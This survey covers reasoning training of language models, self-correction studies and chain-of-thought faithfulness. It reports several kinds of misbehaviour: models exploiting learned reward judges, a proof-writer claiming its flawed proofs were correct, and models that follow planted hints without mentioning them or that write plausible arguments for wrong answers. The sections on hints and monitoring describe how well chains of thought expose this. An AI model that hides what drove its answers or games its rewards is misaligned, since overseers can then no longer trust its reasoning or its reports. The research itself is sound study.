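Companies then began to train models to reason at length without a special prompt. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was among the first models trained to do this with large-scale reinforcement learning, but OpenAI published few details. DeepSeek's R1 is the best-documented case. DeepSeek released it in January 2025 with open weights and a long technical paper, a version of which appeared in Nature that September.

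### Rewarding answers that a program can check

The usual method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It needs questions whose answers a program can check, and it repeats four steps:

1. The model writes a group of answers to the same question. DeepSeek used groups of 16.
2. A program rewards each answer. In mathematics it compares the final result with the known one, and in programming it runs the code on test cases.
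3. The training software works out each answer's advantage, which measures how well it did compared with the rest of its group.
4. The software adjusts the weights to make answers with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable.

In DeepSeek's version, the advantage of answer i is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / (standard deviation)

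Suppose two of eight answers are right and earn a reward of 1, while the other six earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433, so each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If seven of the eight were right, each right answer would get only about +0.38. A right answer therefore changes the model more when right answers are rare. But if all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

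Training assigns a single advantage to the whole answer, so a pointless detour in a successful chain of thought gets the same credit as the step that solved the problem. A lucky guess also earns the full reward. Useful steps receive more credit than useless ones only over many answers, because they appear more often in the successful ones.

Two brakes keep the model from changing too much at once. For each answer, training tries to increase

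min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A) − βD

Here ρ is the answer's probability under the new weights divided by its probability under the old ones. The clip function keeps ρ within ε of 1, so raising a right answer's probability beyond that range adds no further credit. D measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy of itself, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving.

### R1-Zero and the "aha moment"

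DeepSeek first applied this method to a base model, which had learned only to predict text, and called the result R1-Zero. The model saw no worked solutions during the reinforcement learning. DeepSeek rewarded it only for correct answers and for using a set format that separated its reasoning from its answer. DeepSeek did not use a neural network to judge the reasoning, because its researchers had found that models learn to exploit such judges.

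R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. Taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7%. Accuracy on the hardest of the five levels in the MATH collection went from about 55% to 90%.

Its answers also grew steadily longer, although the training did not reward length. The researchers contributed to this growth at step 8,200, when they doubled the maximum length of an answer to 65,536 tokens and both length and accuracy jumped. *DeepSeek-R1* nonetheless attributes the growth solely to the model's own adaptation.

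The "aha moment" comes from an intermediate version of R1-Zero that was solving the equation √(a − √(a + x)) = x. After some algebra, it wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here," then went back to the original equation and started again. The researchers also use the phrase for a sudden increase in the word "wait" in the model's reflections. The word was nearly absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000. The combined frequency of a longer list of reflective words, including "mistake", "verify" and "check", rose five- to sevenfold over training.

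The counts show that the model's style changed, but not that it learned to reflect. Longer answers have room for more of these words, and the use of "wait" surged at about the time the length limit went up. The base model also started with examples, because its training data included a great deal of mathematics and code, and some web pages that contained answers written by OpenAI's models.

### Does training create ability or make it reliable?

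The rise from 15.6% to 77.9% could mean that R1-Zero learned to solve problems beyond its base model, or that it now reliably solves problems the base model solved only occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to separate these possibilities by giving base models many more attempts. They tested open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the base models caught up and usually overtook them.

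If a base model has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts is

1 − 0.98²⁵⁶ ≈ 99.4%

Training that raises the 2% to 60% makes a single attempt thirty times as likely to succeed, yet it can hardly improve on 99.4%.

Coverage, the share of problems a model can solve within many attempts, may even fall. The base model might also solve a second problem 2% of the time. If training raises the success rate on the first problem to 90% and lowers it on the second to zero, average accuracy on one attempt rises from 2% to 45%, but coverage at 256 attempts falls from 99.4% to 50%. Yue and colleagues saw a milder version of this when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics. The table gives the model's results on problems it hadn't trained on.

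| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Yue and colleagues' claim that base models consistently do better is too strong even for their own data. When they compared six training algorithms on these problems, three finished marginally above the base model at 256 attempts, and all six did on the easier MATH-500. There is stronger evidence that coverage changed little at first and fell as training continued.

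A base model with hundreds of attempts may also get some answers by luck. To check, the researchers read the chains of thought for the hardest problems the models solved. On GSM8K, the base model wrote at least one valid chain for 24 of 25 such problems. On AIME, it did so for five of six, leaving out one unclear case.

One of the chains printed in the paper as correct is less convincing than these figures. The problem asks how many residents of a town own all four of certain items. After two failed attempts, the base model uses a valid formula but writes 1,924 for a sum that comes to 2,024 and 805 for one that comes to 905. The two errors cancel out, so the final answer of 73 is right. Still, without any reasoning training, the model used a valid method and identified the results of its earlier attempts as impossible.

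Yue and colleagues conclude that a model's reasoning remains limited to what its base model could already do. In one comparison where each model had many attempts at AIME problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 19 of those same 23. But a distilled model, which learns from chains of thought written by a stronger model, beat its base model at every number of attempts, presumably because the stronger model's text contained methods that the base model would hardly ever have produced.

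### Evidence that training can reach new solutions

Their own training runs lasted at most 450 steps, compared with 10,400 for R1-Zero, so longer training might still expand coverage. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Liu and colleagues (2025) found that coverage did expand with prolonged training, an approach known as ProRL.

Cheng and colleagues trained two models, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 3 12B, on 48,000 mathematics problems. Like Yue and colleagues, they most often found that training improved single attempts but lowered coverage at 1,024 attempts. But on BoxNet, a task that the Qwen base model rarely solved, training raised pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. Large gains in coverage generally came where the base model's coverage was low. Training lasted only 200 steps, so its length can't fully explain these gains.

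*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracks the problems that a base model failed on all 256 attempts. Some of them became solvable during training, while a growing number of others stopped being solvable, so a fall in the total number of solvable problems can hide real gains. However, a model with a 0.2% chance of success per attempt fails 256 times in a row about 60% of the time, so the base model would also solve some of these problems if it had another 256 attempts. In a second, more persuasive experiment, the researchers trained only on the hardest group of problems, and coverage on difficult tests rose above the base model's.

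Training can also help a model reach new solutions without teaching it any new step. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of completing a chain of reasoning shrinks exponentially with its length. For example, a model that gets each of twenty independent steps right 60% of the time completes the chain about once in 27,000 attempts. If training on shorter problems raises each step to 95%, the model completes it 36% of the time. The model could already do every step, but for practical purposes the solution is new. "Bounded by the base model" is therefore a much weaker limit than it sounds, because a base model can in principle produce almost any text given enough attempts.

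### How a model loses solutions it already had

Cheng and colleagues explain the losses by separating the choice of a method from its execution. They had another language model sort answers to 240 questions by method. With the same number of answers from each model, the base model used an average of 3.24 methods per question and the trained model used 2.66. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a method absent from the base model's 16 answers to the same question. On one programming problem, all 16 of the base model's answers compared every pair of positions directly, while 11 of the trained model's 16 used a faster search.

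That doesn't show that training invented these methods. A method that the base model uses 5% of the time will be missing from 16 answers about 44% of the time. In the mathematical model that Cheng and colleagues propose, training invents nothing. It only changes how often the model picks each method from a fixed stock. If the model executes a suitable method perfectly, its chance of success after training is

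π₀(S ∩ M) / π₀(S)

M is the set of methods that work on the problem, S is the set that training favours, and π₀ is the probability the base model gives to a set. Suppose the base model chooses method A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%, and only C works. If training favours B and C, success rises from 20% to 40% (0.2 / 0.5). If it favours A and B, success falls to zero. The same mechanism explains both gains and losses, but it assumes a fixed set of methods, so it can't show whether real training ever adds a new one.

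The losses may be concentrated among problems that the base model rarely solves, since there is no coverage to lose on those it never solves. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that training can make the model settle on a wrong approach before a rare correct one appears among the sampled answers. If each answer has a 2% chance of being correct, a group of 16 contains no correct answer 72% of the time.

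*Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) also reports narrowing. A model's answers to questions from its training become so alike that the similarity reveals which questions it trained on. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026), training changed what the model was likely to write but did not reshape its internal representations of arithmetic errors. This second finding covers only a narrow part of reasoning, and other parts could have changed.

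Overall, the evidence suggests that this training mostly makes existing abilities more reliable, and sometimes combines them into solutions that were practically out of reach. Someone who asks once and can't check the answer benefits greatly when the chance of a correct answer rises from 2% to 60%, wherever the ability came from. Lost coverage matters mainly to people who can run hundreds of attempts and check them all, for instance when searching for a formal proof.

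Whether reinforcement learning teaches a model new methods or draws out ones the base model already had matters a great deal for a theory of reasoning. If the base model already had them, it learned them by predicting text, and an account of how models come to reason should start there. If reinforcement learning can discover methods that models had not learned from text, then human writing sets less of a limit on what models can learn.

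### Habits that must come first

Training can't reward a way of working that never appears in the model's answers. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues studied the consequences in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) using Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, players can make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

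In one study, two small models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, received identical training. Both began with similarly low scores, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama only 30%. The researchers looked for four habits in the models' answers: checking results, backtracking from a failed approach, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. Before training, Qwen showed all four more often than Llama did, and its improvement coincided with a rise in checking and backtracking. Llama did little of either throughout training.

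To test whether the habits made the difference, Gandhi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on example solutions that displayed them, then applied the same reinforcement learning as before. Llama now did about as well as Qwen. Examples whose final answers were all wrong worked equally well, provided they showed the habits. Llama had lacked a tendency to try something else when an attempt failed, which a wrong solution can demonstrate, and the later training rewards correct answers anyway.

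Empty chains of thought, and chains of placeholder tokens as long as the real examples, left Llama at about 30% to 35%, so extra length alone didn't help. The researchers also gave Llama additional pretraining on mathematical web pages rich in the four habits, rewritten as questions with worked reasoning. It then matched Qwen, while a version trained on similar material without the habits improved little.

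The controls are good evidence that the habits caused the improvement, at least for one game and two small models. Which habits help probably depends on the task. In Countdown, reinforcement learning strengthened checking and backtracking but weakened the other two habits when all four were present. Late in training, Qwen stopped commenting on its failed attempts and tried one combination after another until it found the answer. Counting phrases such as "let me check" would miss this kind of checking.

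### Beyond answers that a program can check

No program can mark an essay or a piece of advice as simply right or wrong. For such requests, DeepSeek trained reward models, which are networks that score answers by learned preferences. A model in training can exploit them more easily than a fixed rule. In one run, the reward kept rising while the model's programming performance fell. DeepSeek therefore used preference rewards in only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final training stage.

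R1's development gives some idea of how far reasoning training carries over to other tasks. R1-Zero's chains of thought were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek built R1 in several stages. The table shows R1's scores across these stages on AIME and on two tests in which GPT-4 Turbo compares answers to open-ended requests.

| Model or stage | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 | ArenaHard |
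|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 24.7% | 53.6% |
| After a few thousand conversational examples | 59.0% | 50.1% | 77.0% |
| After reasoning training | 74.0% | 55.8% | 73.2% |
| After 800,000 varied examples | 78.1% | 62.1% | 75.6% |
| R1, after final reinforcement learning | 79.8% | 87.6% | 92.3% |

The reasoning stage added 15 points on AIME but only about six on AlpacaEval, and it lowered the ArenaHard score by about four. The big gains on open-ended requests came at the end, when DeepSeek added preference rewards. DeepSeek had trained the helpfulness reward model on comparisons that DeepSeek-V3 made in ArenaHard's prompt format, so some of those gains may come from R1 learning to write answers that this kind of judge rates highly.

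*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) finds a similar split in a more controlled comparison. One version of a model was trained on mathematics with checkable answers, and another on chat prompts with a reward model that never saw a reference answer. They scored 79.8% and 79.2% on MATH-500 and gained 24.4 and 23.8 points on a programming test, though the mathematics questions included almost no programming. On open-ended requests, however, versions with nearly the same accuracy had AlpacaEval scores ranging from 29.9 to 61.2.

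The study attributes the higher MATH-500 scores to fewer reasoning errors rather than tidier formatting. Chat prompts can hardly have taught the model much new mathematics, so both kinds of training probably made it better at using what it already knew.

Such transfer isn't guaranteed even between tasks with clear answers. When Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen and Gemma on the same mathematics problems, the two models' scores moved in opposite directions on many tasks outside mathematics. Adding 5,000 programming problems improved Qwen's programming but not all its other skills. A higher mathematics score is therefore a poor guide to how well a model reasons about law or history, and a developer would have to test those subjects directly.

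## Can models find and correct their own mistakes?

Reinforcement learning can make a model more likely to check its work, but this helps only if the checks find errors. Suppose a model is asked how many pencils remain after someone takes 30 from 17 boxes of 24. It writes 17 × 24 = 398, subtracts 30 and answers 368. To correct itself, it has to detect the error, locate the faulty step, and fix that step and everything that depends on it. Adding the 30 back gives 398, which isn't a multiple of 24. This check detects an error but doesn't show whether it came from the multiplication or the subtraction. To fix the error, the model has to change 398 to 408 and the answer to 378.

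A model may manage one step of self-correction and fail at another. Tyen and colleagues (2024) reported that language models couldn't find reasoning errors but could correct them when given their location. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) also cites work that attributes failures of self-correction to poor error detection.

### Asking a model to review its answer

In 2023, several research groups reported that language models gave better answers after reviewing their first ones. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen et al., 2023) showed that much of this improvement came from outside help. In two of the earlier studies, the experimenters compared each answer with the correct one and stopped the review as soon as they matched, so the model could fix wrong answers without any risk of changing right ones.

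Huang and colleagues removed this signal. Each model answered a question, criticised its answer and answered again. After two rounds, every model was less accurate than at the start. The table shows results on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, and CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

| Model and test | First answer | After two reviews | With the correct answer as a signal |
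|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

A little algebra shows why reviews can easily do harm. Let a be the share of first answers that are right, s the share of right answers that the review spoils, and r the share of wrong answers that it repairs. Accuracy after the review is

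a(1 − s) + (1 − a)r

Reviewing its answers improves a model's accuracy only if r/s is greater than a/(1 − a), where a is its initial accuracy, r is the fraction of wrong answers it corrects, and s is the fraction of right answers it makes wrong. The more accurate a model already is, the better its judgement has to be for a review to help. GPT-4 started at 95.5% on GSM8K, so it would have had to correct wrong answers at more than 21 times the rate at which it made right ones wrong.

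If the experimenter stops the review whenever the model's answer is correct, the model can't change a correct answer to a wrong one, so even guessing helps. On questions with five options, a model that picks at random from the options it hasn't tried would correct half of its errors, on average, in two rounds. GPT-3.5 corrected about 57% of its errors on CommonSenseQA, so most of its improvement there could have come from guessing.

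Some other reported gains came from unequal comparisons. Three copies of a model scored 83.0% on GSM8K after debating their answers for two rounds, which took nine responses in total. Taking the most common of nine separate answers gave 88.2%. In a writing task, a review seemed to help because the request for feedback described the task more fully than the original instructions. With better instructions from the start, the model scored 81.8%, and reviewing its work then lowered the score to 75.1%.

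Some of the losses are too small to be meaningful. For most models, the researchers used only 200 questions from each of these two tests, so GPT-4-Turbo's fall on GSM8K from 91.5% to 90.0% is a difference of three questions. Llama 2's fall from 62.0% to 36.5% is much harder to attribute to chance. All of these models came out before reasoning training became common, so the "yet" in the paper's title was a sensible qualification.

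### The same mistake in two places

A model that doesn't correct an error may be unable to recognise it, or may not check for it. To distinguish these explanations, Tsui put the same error either in a user's message or at the start of the model's own answer. In the simplest example, the error was that 1 + 1 is 3. The model replied that the answer was 2 when the error came from the user, but ended its turn without a correction when the error was in its own answer.

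Tsui measures the difference as a blind spot:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after its own error) / (accuracy after the user's error)

The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training. At that average, a model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time after a user's error would do so only about 28% of the time after the same error in its own text.

This difference may result from where the error appears in the conversation, not from models being more lenient with their own errors. A user's message prompts a new reply, whereas "The answer is 3" looks like the end of one. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of the error's position from the effect of who made it.

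Adding the single word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. It brought several models close to their reasoning counterparts, as their accuracy on the planted errors shows:

| Model without reasoning | Unaided | With "Wait" | Reasoning counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 56.7% | 90.2% | 90.8% |
| phi-4 | 32.5% | 70.1% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.5% | 79.3% | 89.4% |
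| Qwen3-235B | 32.8% | 85.6% | 87.6% |

These models could evidently repair the errors once something prompted them to look again. Tsui attributes the missing prompt to training data. The typical answer in ordinary collections of example conversations contains no words such as "wait" or "hold on", while the typical answer in one collection written by a reasoning model contains 170 of them. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from another such collection reduced its blind spot by 76.0%. The test was mathematical but hardly any of those examples were, so the model probably learned a general habit rather than more mathematics.

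Reasoning models had little or no blind spot. Still, planted errors seem to be much easier to catch than the ones models make themselves. When Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as a user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Tsui treats this as a lower bound on the errors that a model knew enough to catch. The models may not have known enough to catch the rest, in which case "Wait" wouldn't help. Every solution in the benchmark contains an error, so the scores don't show how often "Wait" would lead a model to change a correct answer to a wrong one.

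### What happens after the first answer

Reasoning models often keep writing after they have reached an answer. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this changes the answer. The study collected 3,427 chains of thought from each of eight models on five sets of mathematics problems. Another language model marked every point where an answer appeared, and a program checked whether each answer was right. Human reviewers agreed with 94% of the marks in a sample.

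Over 90% of the reflections left the answer unchanged, and in most cases fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer. The text after the first answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of a model's tokens and raised its accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

The 2% figure understates how effective reflection is, because reflection can't improve an answer that is already correct. If a model's first answers are right 80% of the time and reflection raises that to 83%, it has corrected a net 15% of the wrong answers. That is still a modest improvement for up to half of the tokens, unless the user also values the extra grounds for confidence.

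Kang and colleagues also count corrections only after the first complete answer. If a model writes 398 and changes it to 408 before subtracting, the correction counts as part of the first try. Tsui thinks corrections made along the way partly explain why reasoning models do better on benchmarks. The two studies are compatible, since a model could correct itself often while working and rarely afterwards.

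Reflection in the training data seems to improve a model's first answer more than its later corrections. Kang and colleagues trained two small models on chains of thought cut off after one to six answers, keeping the total amount of text the same. Models trained on chains with six answers were about four points more accurate than those trained on chains with one. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points and later corrections for only 0.3. Kang and colleagues suggest that the longer chains show a model several routes to the same result. These problems were all mathematical, but *Illusions of reflection* (2025) reports systematic failures of reflection on an open-ended task too.

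### Training a model to check proofs

A model can also learn to check work as a separate task. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to check mathematical proofs. Rewarding correct final answers doesn't work for proofs, because the question already gives the conclusion. The researchers also found that models trained with that reward often accepted proofs with obvious flaws.

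They started from 17,503 competition problems. One model wrote proofs, and mathematicians scored a sample of them: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor errors or gaps, and 0 for a fatally flawed one. A second model, the verifier, learned to list a proof's faults and predict its score. With s for the mathematicians' score and s′ for the verifier's prediction, part of its reward was

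score reward = 1 − |s′ − s|

That left a loophole, because the verifier could score a bad proof correctly while inventing its faults. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a meta-verifier to judge whether the faults were real and justified the score. Including its judgement in the verifier's reward raised the average quality of the verifier's analyses, as rated by the meta-verifier, from 0.85 to 0.96 without making the proof scores less accurate.

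The verifier then supplied the reward for a model that wrote proofs. At first this model tended to call its own proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws in them. To change this, Shao and colleagues made it assess each proof it wrote, and rewarded it (leaving out a condition on format) with

0.76 × (score of the proof) + 0.24 × (quality of the self-assessment)

The self-assessment counts as good if its score is accurate and the faults it lists are real. A fatally flawed proof that the model calls perfect earns nothing, but the same proof earns 0.24 if the model describes its faults accurately. A correct proof with an accurate assessment earns 1. The model therefore earns more by admitting an error than by hiding it, and the most by fixing the error before it finishes.

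For the hardest problems, the trained model wrote 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times. It took the best proofs, rewrote them to address the faults listed in the checks, and repeated this until one proof passed all 64 checks, for up to 16 rounds. Mathematicians then judged the results. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates; the best human score was 90. When it failed to solve a problem fully, it could usually identify the real faults in its proof.

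This is good evidence that a model can find and repair its own errors without outside feedback while it works, though its training to do so began with human scores. The number of attempts alone probably doesn't explain the results, because proofs of problems from the Olympiad's shortlist kept improving as the model had more rounds to revise them. However, that improvement was measured by the same verifier that the model had been trained to satisfy.

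Passing 64 checks is also weaker evidence than passing 64 independent ones, because the same network does every check. If each check had an independent 10% chance of catching a flaw, all 64 would miss it only about 0.1% of the time, but a kind of flaw that this network never detects will pass every time.

A formal proof checker such as Lean avoids that weakness because it applies fixed rules, so a convincing style doesn't affect the result. But someone has to translate the proof into the checker's language first, and people still have to check that the formal statement matches the original.

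### When is checking easier than solving?

A verifier is most useful when checking an answer is easier than finding it. For example, 8,051 is 83 × 97. Finding those factors by trying one prime after another takes 23 divisions, but checking them takes one multiplication. If a model claims that 8,053 is prime, there are no factors to multiply. The obvious check is to try all 24 primes up to its square root, which is the same work as answering the original question.

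Proofs fall somewhere in between. A verifier can reject a proof after finding one bad step, but has to check every step before accepting it. Confirming a fault that has already been reported is easier still, so Shao and colleagues had the verifier examine each new proof several times, then had the meta-verifier confirm or dismiss the faults it reported. This procedure replaced human scoring in the last two rounds of training.

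For some questions, checking an answer means solving the problem again. To check how many mugs are in a picture, a model has to recount them, and if it mistook a shadow for a mug the first time, it may well do so again. Advice and essays don't even have an agreed standard to check against. A check is more likely to help if it uses a different method from the original work, such as running a program to repeat a calculation that the model did in words.

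### Hints that models use but don't mention

A model can write that it has checked a step without having done so. A chain of thought is faithful if it describes what the network actually did. Researchers often test this by planting a hint in the prompt. If the hint changes the answer, a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint.

Turpin and colleagues (2023) showed that a model's written reasoning may not mention what influenced its answer. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) summarises their study, reporting that text suggesting a particular answer shifted the models' answers, but their reasoning did not mention it. A critical essay, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, says the result rejects the naive picture in which the question leads to the chain of thought, which leads to the answer. Something in the question must also have influenced the answer without appearing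 in the chain of thought.

In Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Chen and colleagues tested whether reasoning models mention the hints they use. Some hints gave a Stanford professor's opinion, and others put the answer in what looked like data about the question. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

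More training on hard mathematics and programming made Claude mention the hints more often, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one test and 20% on another. The researchers also rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to do this more than 99% of the time, but in most settings they mentioned the hint in fewer than 2% of cases. They often wrote an argument for the wrong answer instead. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026), a review, notes that Lindsey and colleagues, looking inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, similarly found it composing plausible reasoning to support an answer it had already received.

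Some more recent models mention hints much more often, at least in the text they write before the visible answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) examined 10,506 cases in which 12 open models had followed a misleading hint. In only 11.8% of cases did the model not mention the hint anywhere, but in more than half, the final answer alone did not reveal the hint's influence.

Faithfulness may not have improved by that much, because the models and questions differ from Chen and colleagues' and the scoring method can greatly change the measured rate. *Lie to Me* (2026) scored the same responses in two ways and got faithfulness rates of 69.7% and 82.6%. Newer models may also ignore the hints, which leaves fewer cases to study. Anthropic reported this for Claude Opus 4, in a passage quoted by *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*.

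Researchers also disagree about whether leaving out a hint makes a chain of thought unfaithful. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) argues against treating the text as an explanation of the model, and estimates that almost a quarter of recent papers using chains of thought treat it that way. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replies that a chain can be faithful without mentioning the hint. People's explanations leave things out too. An omission matters most when the missing information would have changed the reader's mind, and someone deciding whether to trust an answer would surely want to know that it came from a planted hint.

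### Text that explains and text that computes

Some of the text a model writes is part of its calculation, and some only describes its reasoning. In the puzzle with the row of cups, "BCADE" is part of the calculation because the model reads it on the next pass to work out the next row. "I considered all the swaps carefully" is only a description, and the model might do just as well without it. *State over Tokens* (2025) makes a related distinction between tokens as carriers of a calculation's state and the same tokens as English prose.

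*Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) tested which parts of a chain of thought a model needs. Keeping only the numbers and symbols had little effect on performance, so the models mainly needed the intermediate results. Replacing each number with a single special token improved results on five-digit multiplication but worsened them on another task with larger numbers.

This distinction may explain why hints go unmentioned. A model can take in "the answer is A" within one forward pass, so it doesn't have to write anything about it. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) tested what happens when a model does have to write out its reasoning to use a hint. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3-235B mathematics questions that the models had failed to solve in ten attempts, together with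 a clue to the answer. Some clues stated the answer outright. Others had to be worked out, such as 4,002 plus the number of characters in a Latin phrase.

METR collected 21,272 responses in which the clue was too complex for the model to use without a chain of thought. A model plausibly hid both the steps and its use of the clue in only three of them. Dhoot's *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* found a similar pattern in 11 models, which followed simple hints without saying so but hardly ever did this with hints that required computation.

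METR's result depends on a relaxed definition of faithfulness, under which a chain of thought is faithful if it contains every major step. Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 * 2". A model that claims to have dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, and then adds 7, passes even though the dream is made up. Under the strict definition, which requires the model to say that it used the clue, the models were unreliable even on complex clues. METR also had to use an unusual prompt to get the models to use the clues, and that prompt could have made them more likely to disclose that they had done so.

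Text of this kind is still useful for monitoring. Another language model that saw only the question and the response detected 99.3% of the cases where a model had used a clue, and correctly cleared 96.2% of the others. The detector's usefulness depends on how common the behaviour is. If one response in a thousand used a clue, it would flag about 39 responses in every thousand, and about 38 of those would be false alarms.

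A model's written reasoning can help produce its answer and still omit something that influenced it. *Thought Branches* (2025) considers the possibility that a hint slightly biases the reasoning at many points. Each sentence would then influence the next, but none would state why the reasoning drifted towards one answer. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted invented thoughts into models' reasoning, such as a reason to leave Einstein out of an answer. The insertions affected what the models wrote, but the models didn't disclose this.

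### Useful steps that belong to another problem

*Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) found that the text a model uses to compute an answer doesn't have to mean what it appears to mean, although it has in the cases so far. The researchers, who include Subbarao Kambhampati, one of the sceptics about reasoning models, trained networks with about 380 million parameters to find paths through mazes of 30 × 30 cells. Some networks learned from the solutions alone. Others also learned to write out the steps of A*, a standard search algorithm, before giving the path. For a third set, the researchers swapped the steps between mazes, so that every example showed a search through the wrong maze.

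On the type of maze used in training, networks trained only on solutions found a correct path 10.0% of the time, compared with 79.9% for those trained with correct steps and 83.3% for those trained with swapped steps. On a more open type of maze, networks trained with correct steps found a correct path 56.2% of the time, and those trained with swapped steps did so 89.1% of the time. The networks trained with swapped steps never wrote a valid search of the maze they were given.

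It isn't clear how the irrelevant steps help. They may give the network extra computation before it answers, as rows of dots do, although dots helped larger models far less. The network may also store something useful in the sequence that an A* checker can't detect. Or it may have learned to ignore the content of its written search, so that errors in the search don't lead to wrong answers.

The study's other main argument is weaker. Valmeekam and colleagues say that valid steps and correct answers are only loosely connected, because networks trained on correct steps sometimes found the right path after an invalid search. But in their first type of maze, 97.7% of the correct paths followed a valid search. Their rules also count a search as invalid if it doesn't lead to the path that the network gives, so a valid search should always come with a correct path. The connection is therefore close,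 at least on familiar mazes. It weakened as the mazes got harder, and only 51.8% of correct paths followed a valid search on the hardest ones.

Nothing in maze-only training requires a small network to use "create" and "close", the two commands in its search, in their usual sense. A large language model learns from a vast amount of text that uses words in their ordinary sense, so its written steps may well be more closely tied to their content. However, the researchers reported broadly consistent results when they fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on the same mazes.

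Reinforcement learning on final answers can weaken the link between correct answers and valid steps. When Valmeekam and colleagues applied it to the network trained on correct steps through the open mazes, accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of correct paths that followed a valid search fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. That share stayed at about 98% in the first type of maze, so the decline isn't inevitable. Rewarding the steps, as Shao and colleagues did for proofs, favors valid ones. Even then, a valid proof shows that the conclusion is true but doesn't show how the network came to write it.

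## Does thinking for longer give better answers?

A longer chain of thought gives a model more room to store and check intermediate results, so it should help. The evidence looks contradictory because it mixes two comparisons. Some researchers raise the limit on how much a model can write for the same question. Others set no limit and compare the model's long answers with its short ones.

The second comparison can mislead, because models tend to give longer answers to harder questions. Suppose a model uses 2,000 tokens on each easy question and gets 95% right, but uses 10,000 on each hard question and gets 40% right. Its long answers are correct much less often than its short ones. But if it had been stopped at 2,000 tokens on the hard questions, it might have got only 10% of them right.

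Comparing several answers to the same question removes the difference in difficulty, but an answer can still be long because the attempt was failing. A model that goes wrong early may spend thousands of tokens trying to recover and then fail anyway.

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, made both comparisons with one model and found that making it think for longer helped, even though its naturally long answers were worse. They trained s1-32B, which has 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 worked solutions. Whenever it was about to end its reasoning, they blocked the ending and added "Wait" to make it continue. This raised its score on AIME 2024 from 50% to 57%. They also sampled answers until they got one below a chosen length, and the model's score fell as they raised the limit from 3,500 tokens to 16,000. In one problem they inspected, the shorter answer used the right approach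 from the start, while the longer one kept backtracking.

### Ways to spend more computation

*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) distinguishes three ways to use more test-time compute. A model can refine one answer step by step (sequential), produce several separate answers (parallel), or decide for itself how long to think, as reasoning models do. Adding "Wait" is a crude way to force a model to continue sequentially.

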